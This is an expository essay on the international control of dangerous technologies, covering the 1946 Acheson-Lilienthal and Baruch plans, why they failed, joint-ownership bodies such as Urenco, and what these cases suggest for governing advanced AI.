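# International Control of Dangerous Technologies: Institutional Models, Legitimacy and Morality

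## What does it mean to control a technology internationally?

International control of a technology means that states agree to binding limits on it, and a body that no single state runs oversees those limits. The idea took its modern form in 1945, after the United States built and used the first atomic bombs. States have since applied it in different ways to nuclear energy and chemical weapons. Since 2023, scholars and officials have asked whether it could also work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

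Governments faced two problems in controlling atomic energy in 1945. The uranium and much of the plant that could supply power stations could also supply bombs, so outsiders could not easily tell which of the two a country intended. And no state could make itself safe by restraining only itself, because a rival that went ahead would then have the weapon alone. Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, acknowledged both problems in a joint statement that November (Truman Library, 1945). They said that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no nation could expect to keep a monopoly of it. Because military and industrial uses depended largely on the same processes, they declined to share the industrial details until enforceable safeguards existed.

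The Franck Report (1945), which scientists on the American bomb project wrote for the Secretary of War, argued that purely national measures would fail. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, since physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. Trying to monopolize uranium would fail too, because although Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some of its own. Building a bigger arsenal might even invite attack, since an enemy afraid of being outgunned would have a reason to strike first. The scientists guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

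### From uranium to a bomb

A material is fissile if its atomic nuclei split when slow neutrons strike them. *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, describes how this splitting, called fission, releases energy in reactors and bombs. Each fission typically releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough material is in one place (a critical mass), this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction steady and draws off the heat, while a bomb lets it multiply in an instant. Fission releases about a hundred million times as much energy per atom as an ordinary chemical reaction, and the fission of about a kilogram of material was enough to destroy Hiroshima.

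Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) found this encouraging in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a study for the US State Department, because control would be vastly harder if common clay or iron would serve. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile form. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. A bomb-maker can solve this problem in two ways.

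One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use uranium at about 90 per cent. Making reactor fuel completes most of the enrichment needed for weapons. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven. It must remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent, but only about 148 more to reach 90 per cent. The same kind of machine, usually a gas centrifuge, can do both jobs.

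The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which is also fissile. Chemists then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. The quantities involved are small. IPFM estimates that North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon could make up to 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. North Korea declared that it had used 2 kilograms in its 2006 test.

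Making the fissile material is the hardest step towards a nuclear bomb. *Fissile materials*, by Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, calls access to it the main technical barrier to a state that wants the bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, gives a rough measure of the difficulty. Engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pursued three enrichment methods in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, while Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. These two sites took about 84 per cent of the $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, took about 4 per cent.

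The barrier is lower than it was, though. Barnard and colleagues noted that the Oak Ridge plants were huge and used a lot of power, but warned that no law of nature required this. By about 1983 Pakistan had made its first bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges whose technology the engineer A. Q. Khan had smuggled out of Europe. Even so, every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which is a good reason to start there when trying to control the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) credits the Franck Report with treating nuclear materials as the choke point before the first bomb was dropped.

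### Why a simple ban would not do

A technology is dual-use when its peaceful and harmful uses share the same materials, equipment or knowledge. India's early nuclear programme is the standard example. It was officially only for peaceful development, but IPFM observes that its leaders always had the military possibilities in mind. Their CIRUS reactor, built to a Canadian design and started up in 1960, made weapon-grade plutonium, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

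The overlap between civilian and military uses is now very large. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's separated plutonium at about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025, of which about 430 tonnes was not available for weapons. Britain had declared 116.8 tonnes of its plutonium civilian, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owned 44.4 tonnes. Obligations or declarations keep much of this material out of bombs, but governments can change their minds. Plutonium can also move from military to civilian use. In May 2025 the United States dropped a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry.

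The Franck scientists saw that dual use would complicate any scheme of control. Under one plan they sketched, resident agents of an international board would watch the mines, and each country would get too little uranium for large-scale production. This would have prevented both bombs and nuclear power. Their alternative would allow unlimited production but track every pound of uranium mined. It would permit nuclear power, but a country could stockpile material and quickly convert it to weapons if it left the agreement. To address that danger, they passed on a suggestion that producers dilute the pure material so that it could run an engine but not a bomb. Barnard and colleagues thought reversing the dilution would take a large technical effort, but they expected the line between safe and dangerous material to shift as the science advanced.

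In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these early proposals, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that dual use led policymakers to rule out an outright ban, which would have given up the benefits. Policymakers instead looked for institutions that could reduce the danger while allowing useful applications.

Nuclear technology at least requires a scarce physical ingredient, whereas other dual-use technologies depend more on knowledge. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) opens with a small North Carolina drug company that used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far deadlier. Software and data are easy to copy, so proposals for controlling AI tend to focus on compute, the specialised chips and data centres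 that developers need to train and run large models.

### The range of models

Governments have two basic ways to control a dangerous technology internationally. Under internationalisation, an international body owns or operates it. Control through states leaves it in national hands, but states accept common rules and outside inspection. Actual schemes vary a good deal in how much power they take from the state.

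Shared norms are the least demanding way to restrain a technology. In 1975, a group of biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. They had suspended the research beforehand and resumed it under the new rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this a success, but a limited one, because the only penalty was professional disapproval, which did not prevent the later birth of gene-edited babies. Such norms are also not international control in the strict sense, because they do not bind governments.

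Export controls restrict the sellers of a technology. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states exchange information and control transfers of weapons and their precursors to countries outside the group. Such controls are comparatively easy to set up because the receiving countries need not consent, but they are easily weakened because firms in the supplying countries want the sales. Wassenaar replaced a stricter Cold War committee after the Soviet threat had gone.

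A treaty with an inspectorate goes further. States promise not to do certain things, and an agency checks whether they comply. The best-known case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is still control through states, however intrusive the inspections, because the agency owns none of the plants it inspects.

Internationalisation begins when several states jointly own a plant and share what it makes. Each partner can watch the others from the inside. Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and Germany set up, is an example. The partners may still run national plants elsewhere.

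An international monopoly removes that freedom by allowing only the international body to carry out the dangerous activity. The American proposals of 1946, for example, called for an atomic authority that would own the mines and the main plants. Violations become easy to recognise because any such plant run by anyone else is a violation, whereas inspectors under a treaty must judge whether a lawful plant is serving an unlawful purpose. But a monopoly also requires states to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

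### Four options for military technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify these and other models by who enforces the rules (professions and firms, national governments, or an international body) and by the stage at which the rules apply (a technology's development, spread, or use). They argue that most of the models cannot govern what states do in their own military sectors.

How much enforcement international norms need depends on the kind of problem states face. When states all want a common standard and only need to agree on which one, norms can hold without much enforcement because no state gains by departing from them. An arms race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither armed. Professional disapproval will not stop a government in that position from arming, and national standards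 often exempt national security work. The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is the threat of retaliation in later rounds, but this may also fail because a single breach could make the cheater too strong to punish.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four options potentially viable. One, "NPT+", combines non-proliferation with norms of use. A few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, agree among themselves how they may use it, and compensate everyone else with a share of the benefits. They think this is the most feasible of the multilateral options. It has a strong precedent in the nuclear regime, and it appeals to powerful states because it protects their lead. But it does little to restrain the powers that keep the technology. That proved tolerable with nuclear weapons, because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from extra warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe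 see no obvious plateau of this kind in the strategic value of AI. If there is none, the powers that keep AI would have reason to go on racing each other.

Intrusive monitoring would cover every state, including the great powers. Either governments would enforce agreed caps on the technology, or an international body would enforce them with its own powers, for example by making large AI training runs impossible without its permission. This would address dangers that arise during development, which a club of unrestrained powers would not. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers gave up a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Biological weapons are not a clear case, because the powers that renounced them in 1972 already had nuclear weapons or the protection of an ally that did.

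Their remaining two options both concentrate the most advanced technology in one place. An international monopoly does so by agreement and would need less invasive monitoring than a system of caps, though a state or group of states might capture the body that runs it. In de facto dominance, one power gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up, whether through economies of scale, a lead that keeps growing, or deliberate use of a temporary advantage to shut others out. This is not international control, since nobody else has agreed to it, but it is included because it may happen if the other options fail. The United States was briefly in such a position after 1945 and did not use it to shut others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to count on the same restraint from whoever builds transformative AI, and they think it is too soon to say which of the four options would govern AI best.

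### Practicality, legitimacy and morality

Whether any of these schemes is a good idea depends on three separate tests.

A scheme is practical if states would agree to it and it would then work. Inspection works if detecting a violation and responding to it together take less time than the violator needs to finish. Barnard and colleagues applied this test to the kind of power reactor they thought safe to leave in national hands. A country that seized the fuel from one would need perhaps two or three years to make a few weapons, which left time to act. They also wanted a plan whose collapse would leave a country such as the United States no worse off than its rivals. States would also be more likely to agree to such a plan, since few governments will sign an agreement that could leave them exposed.

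Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. A club of states that hold a technology may be practical, but others can still question why those particular states should belong to it. The Asilomar biologists faced a similar complaint, because the public had little say in rules that affected everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that international bodies tend to reflect the balance of power at the time of their founding, and that states contest them more as that balance shifts.

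The moral question is whether a scheme wrongs anyone, even if it works. Rationing uranium ore might well have prevented an arms race, but it would also have withheld nuclear power from countries that had no intention of attacking anyone. Inspection can wrong people more directly. Barnard and colleagues thought that a system relying on inspection alone would need 300 inspectors for a single large enrichment plant, and that the inspectors would have to check on individuals as well as instruments. Barnard and colleagues also thought it would be especially important to keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students lived and worked.

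## Why did the 1946 plan for an international atomic authority fail?

In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union answered with a proposal to ban atomic weapons. The two governments never came close to a compromise, and by the end of 1949 both had the bomb.

The American proposal began with a study by Barnard and colleagues, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that ordered it. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led the group of five consultants who wrote it. Three others were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run Los Alamos during the war. Zaidi and Dafoe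 credit Oppenheimer with teaching the group the science and doing most of the drafting.

### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

Barnard and his fellow consultants first looked for a workable inspection system. In the scheme most people had in mind, governments would keep their own mines and reactors, admit inspectors, and promise not to make bombs. The consultants unanimously decided that this offered no prospect of security.

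Some of their reasons were technical. A country could divert material at any point between the mine and the weapon, so inspectors would have to watch every stage and every route between stages. They would also have to understand the plants as well as the operators did and keep up with a fast-changing field, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They doubted that good scientists would take a job auditing other people's work for signs of bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads. They expected people in host countries, Americans as much as anyone, to resent foreigners who questioned staff of every rank and saw industrial secrets. A government that doubted its rival's promise would also be tempted to start a secret programme of its own as insurance.

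All of these problems came from letting rival governments run plants that could make bomb material. The consultants therefore proposed an international monopoly of such work, so that the existence of a national uranium mine would itself be a "red light". A government might still hide one mine or plant, but the consultants thought nobody could hide a whole bomb programme because it needed so many large and unusual undertakings. They also expected an authority that built and ran reactors to attract better people than a police force would, and those people would know what to look for.

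### Dangerous and safe activities

The proposal depended on a line between activities that the authority had to control and those it could leave to countries and companies. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of bomb-making, or could do so after small alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. On this test they listed four dangerous activities:

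- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material once it has uranium to start with
- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science was the most clearly safe activity. Small research reactors were also safe, because they held and produced too little material to be dangerous. The consultants were less sure about power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but they would have allowed these too if the authority first diluted, or "denatured", the fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. Countries would have leased the fuel from the authority, which would have approved each reactor's design and visited the reactor often. The authority would still have been a very large producer of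 power, because its own plants would have had to make the fuel for the safe reactors. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one.

Denaturing turned out to be the plan's weak point. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that later experience has not borne out, and they note that other scientists criticised it soon after publication. The State Department published the study on 28 March. By 9 April, according to a department press release reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, had called leading project scientists together to examine how much safety denaturing offered. The consultants defined any installation with a large stock of ordinary fissile material as dangerous, so without denaturing the authority would have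 had to run nearly all of the world's atomic power stations itself.

### What the authority would own

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stockpiles. It would build and operate all enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and eventually take over the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also research atomic explosives so that no country could surprise it with a new method.

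The authority's geologists would have the right to enter any region to look for ore. For other suspicious sites, the consultants suggested a procedure much like applying for a search warrant. The authority would present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, and if the judges found it adequate, they could ask the government concerned to let the authority in.

The authority would have no army, and the consultants admitted that any United Nations guard at its plants could be little more than a token. They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none held a decisive share. If a government seized the reactors on its own soil, other countries would know that it was preparing for war and could take over similar reactors on theirs. The authority would also keep its stocks small, and denatured where possible, so that a government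 that seized them would need time to make bombs.

The same arrangement was meant to make a collapse of the plan bearable, because the main powers would enter any arms race with roughly equal plants. But in 1946 all the plants were in the United States, and the consultants acknowledged that other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret projects of their own.

### What Baruch changed

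In March 1946 President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and brought in friends with little knowledge of atomic matters to help him revise it. He presented the result, the Baruch Plan, on 14 June.

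Baruch's main addition was punishment. *The Baruch Plan*, the text of his speech on Atomic Archive, calls for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this could have included atomic attack. Baruch argued that once the basic information was widely known, a country that seized a plant might produce a bomb within a year or much less, so other countries would have to detect and respond to the violation very quickly. The consultants had concentrated on making the warning clear and had left the response mostly to the countries that received it.

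Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing punishment for breaking the atomic treaty. The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could each block its decisions. *Faces to the Sun*, Time's report on the session, described a warm reception for the speech, but many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

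Under the plan, the American concessions would come late. According to a news report from the time, the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*, Baruch offered to end bomb production once adequate controls were working under a treaty that renounced the weapon. A survey of Soviet uranium and other resources would come near the beginning, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

Accounts differ on how far Baruch cut back the authority's role. Zaidi and Dafoe say he moved mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005), a short history for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an authority that still owned all uranium mining, processing and enrichment. In both accounts, the authority kept a monopoly on the plants that made bomb material.

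### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Violations would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish them under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that governments kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to everything they did. Gromyko did not propose to take mines or plants out of national control.

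The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were secretly building bombs. OSTI's *International Control*, from a US Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project, explains that the United States was also demobilising its conventional forces quickly and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. It therefore would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

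Neither the American nor the Soviet government seems to have expected the other to accept its proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda value. They think Soviet negotiators also wanted propaganda value, along with information about the American programme.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center paper by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that the Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. Later that month Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as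 a device for preserving the American monopoly. But on 7 November he asked Stalin to approve adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposal. Stalin agreed two days later. In December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on arms reduction that contained most of Molotov's wording.

This concession was limited, because Molotov placed the inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and left the plants under national control. Nine months earlier, the consultants had rejected a system of inspected national plants, even one without a veto.

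At the end of December the Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it. OSTI says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. But the talks continued for almost three more years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948 in which the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. They stopped meeting in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test.

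### The staging problem

Even two governments that wanted an agreement would have struggled to agree on the order of its steps. The United States had bombs, factories and trained people. The Soviet Union had no bombs, but the United States did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium the country had.

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, surveyors would first map Soviet uranium and the Soviet government would reveal its atomic facilities, while the United States kept its bombs. If the Americans withdrew at that point, they would still have all the weapons they had started with and would also know where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. The Soviet Union could withdraw too, but it would have permanently lost its secrecy in exchange for some scientific information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process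 partway through and lose little.

The danger to the Soviet Union was real, because any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have given them targets. Several American generals favoured using force to prevent a Soviet bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war.

Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before any inspectors had shown that they could find a hidden Soviet programme. It would keep its plants and expertise and could build more bombs, but it would have given up part of its lead in return for a promise.

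In a 1946 passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected to the order of steps in the American plan. He said the Soviet Union's only "two cards" were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world, yet he said it was asking to see both Soviet cards before it decided whether to continue.

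Much of the problem was already in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, before Baruch became involved. The report also put control of raw materials first, because a monopoly would mean little while countries might have mines that the authority did not know about. Acheson's committee noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the authority opened. The report assured American readers that a collapse at any point in the transition would leave their country in a favourable position. It gave no similar assurance to the Soviet Union, which would be protected only once the authority had built plants outside the United States.

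The consultants considered most of the remaining schedule a matter for diplomats, because they thought the timing would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked. This was a reasonable way to divide the study, but it left out the hardest problem, which was that the authority could not begin work until the Soviet Union agreed to a first step that might leave it worse off.

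The plan would also have required the United States to take some irreversible steps. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed just to discuss the plan might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. American politicians were nervous about such steps well before Baruch's appointment. In late 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science administrator, proposed a strict sequence that began with an exchange of basic science and ended with the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that December. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

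A trade in smaller steps, with the United States giving up a few bombs for each Soviet region that the surveyors mapped, was possible in principle but had two problems. The United States could have reversed its concession by building more bombs, whereas the Soviet Union had no way to take back information about where its mines were. Trading bombs in instalments would also have revealed the size of the American arsenal, a closely guarded secret, which was only around seven bombs at the end of 1946.

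### Did the veto matter?

Baruch and Gromyko spent much of their time on the veto. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this a mistake, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only punishment that could stop it would be war or the threat of war, even if the veto had been abolished. Keeping the veto would not protect that power from attack, because the other countries would not need the Security Council's permission to go to war. Wallace said in September 1946 that they would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary".

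The treaty terms that delegates discussed later in 1946 support this. A contemporary account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists a ban on any veto that would shield a wilful violator, but also a provision that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Countries that could act in self-defence would have had little need for a Council vote.

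The argument is convincing for punishment but weaker for inspection. A government that could veto a visit to a suspected plant could prevent anyone from discovering a violation, and the treaty terms would have barred that kind of veto too. The Soviet Union also had a political reason to keep its veto. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling organisation to be American in reality. The veto could at least stop a hostile majority from condemning the Soviet Union in the Council's name.

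Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had told the American public so often how important the issue was that he had little room left to compromise.

### Explanations for the failure

The most obvious explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he seemed to fear neither the bomb nor an arms race. He thought the Soviet Union could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb.

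This evidence is not quite conclusive. A government that hoped for an agreement but expected the talks to fail would also have started a bomb programme, and the United States went on building bombs while it negotiated. Gromyko was a well-placed witness, but he was guessing how Stalin would have answered an offer that nobody made.

American support for international control was also thin. Some powerful officials backed it because the public liked the idea, or because they wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame when the talks broke down. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Williams quotes Baruch explaining why the country could insist on its own terms: "After all, we've got it and they haven't".

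That attitude made sense only if the monopoly would last. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. His confidence came partly from a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the organisation behind it controlled 97 per cent of world output. Because the effort was secret, hardly anyone could check his reasoning. Bush and James Conant, another senior science administrator, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stopped them from making that case openly.

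Secrecy also hid how little the monopoly was worth at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs, at least 25 times as many as the United States had. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947. Officials therefore overestimated the size of the American advantage and how long it would last, and both errors made delay seem to carry little risk.

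American domestic politics also hurt the plan's chances. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while the consultants were at work, and public support for international control fell. Opinion was already confused. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Many of the scientists who might have improved the plan were busy in 1946 with a fight in Congress over whether civilians or the military should run atomic energy at home.

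### Was there a missed chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had enough causes of failure that it would have failed even if one had been absent. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which the two powers had equal forces or fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. They also cite a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

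Other writers blame American conduct more. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, says that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and turned hostile when Baruch presented his version. By the same account, Oppenheimer accepted in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but thought that the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, instead of relying on United Nations committees. Wu faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

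These criticisms seem fair, but they do not show that a better-run negotiation would have succeeded. Wu also thinks the upheavals of the early Cold War explain why the talks produced nothing. Oppenheimer had lost hope by mid-1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

We can test the claim of overdetermination by taking the causes away one at a time. Without Baruch's changes, the plan would have had no clause against the veto and less talk of punishment, but the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory to surveyors while the Americans kept their bombs. Without American overconfidence, Washington might have offered to stop making bombs earlier. That would have been a real test of Stalin's intentions, but there is little sign that he would have passed it.

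It is less clear that the plan would have failed if Stalin's ambition were removed and only American reluctance remained. Baruch's team did not want to compromise, but it would presumably have had to accept an agreement on its own terms if a Soviet government had said yes. American reluctance alone might therefore not have sunk the plan. The view that the failure was overdetermined is probably right for 1946, but it depends more on Stalin than a long list of causes suggests.

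The chances of agreement before Hiroshima are harder to judge. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control. An approach then would have come before Stalin's crash programme and the worst of the disputes over Europe. Bohr's contacts with Soviet citizens alarmed Churchill, who described him as close to "mortal crimes". Neither leader made the approach, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

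The Soviet evidence is too thin to fill that gap. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that his early work on Soviet arms policy relied on official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government, and that better sources became available only in the late 1980s. Most of the cables between Stalin and Molotov date from the last three months of 1946, when the Soviet bomb programme was more than a year old. They show that both men followed the negotiations closely, but Holloway warns in the Wilson Center article that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe say they focus on the United States largely because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

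They also caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. It therefore cannot show how often such plans would fail, least of all for a technology such as AI, which private companies are developing. The individual obstacles are a better guide than the outcome. Some of them, such as Stalin's character and Groves's control over information, were specific to 1946, but the staging problem could arise in any negotiation in which one side already has the weapon and the other has only its secrets to offer.

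## Have states ever jointly owned a sensitive technology?

States have jointly owned sensitive technologies several times since 1946, though never on the scale planned for the Atomic Development Authority. Two European companies, Urenco and Eurodif, enriched uranium for several countries, and the IAEA owns a small reserve of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan. Outside the nuclear field, Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites, and the European laboratory CERN runs shared particle accelerators.

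| Body | Owners | Who votes | Who holds the technical secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (1954) | Member states | Each state has one vote | Nobody, because CERN publishes its results |
| Intelsat (1964, private since 2001) | Member states | Members voted in proportion to their use | Members shared the satellite technology, but the United States kept the rockets |
| Urenco (1970) | Britain, the Netherlands and two German utilities, with a third for each country | Three governments have one vote each and must agree | The partner countries, and since 2006 a separate technology company |
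| Eurodif (1973) | France, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as smaller partners | Shareholders voted, but France ran the plant | France |
| IAEA fuel bank (2017) | The IAEA | The IAEA's board sets the rules | Nobody, because the bank has no enrichment plant |

### Urenco

By the late 1960s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each spending heavily on gas centrifuges. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an independent expert group, describes their main motive for joining forces as commercial. A national plant would have given each country a secure supply of reactor fuel, but not at a competitive price. The governments also believed joint management would help stop the technology from spreading. West Germany had another reason to cooperate, because an enrichment plant on its soil was politically sensitive. The first German-owned capacity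 was therefore built in the Netherlands, in a plant the Dutch co-owned and an international team ran.

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, which the UK government published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the business. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so any of them can block an export of equipment, a transfer of information or the site of a new plant. The committee can also give the company binding orders.

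The partners may use centrifuges commercially only through the joint venture. A partner that wants to start new commercial research must offer it to the venture first, and can go ahead alone only if the venture has not accepted within four months. The partners also promised that nothing from the collaboration would help any non-nuclear-weapon state, including Germany and the Netherlands themselves, to get a bomb. Urenco may not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. But the ban on separate work applies only to commercial uses, and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, did not have to put its military programme under the committee.

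Urenco's partners took a long time to integrate their work. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but none of them wanted to give up its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also replaced equal investment in every plant with a formula under which the host country paid two-thirds, and later moved to 90 per cent national ownership, before bringing all the plants back under a single owner. Since a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco has concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany.

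This division of labour makes it harder for a partner to leave. The treaty has allowed withdrawal on a year's notice since its tenth year, and a departing country could probably keep its existing plant running. But the IAEA group thought the country would struggle to make centrifuges for a new plant. That would hinder a government that wanted to take its plant and start a weapons programme, although this obstacle did not exist for the first two decades.

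Urenco's shareholders have never controlled its centrifuge technology. Hibbs and Rengifo explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013) that governments are responsible for protecting the technology, whoever owns the shares. The centrifuge designs are now held by a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva (now Orano) own equally. A committee of four governments oversees the firm's security. The enrichment plants are mostly "black boxes" whose operators cannot see how the centrifuges work. This allowed Urenco to open a plant in New Mexico in 2010 without handing the technology to the United States. The plant is still the only commercial enrichment plant in the country, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026).

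In 2013 the British government and the German utilities wanted to sell their shares. The Dutch government said it would agree only if the three governments could dismiss directors and take away shareholders' votes, and potential buyers found those terms unattractive. The same owners still hold the shares. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the German government was planning to buy the utilities' third for about €4 billion to keep the company under European control.

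### How Khan got the designs

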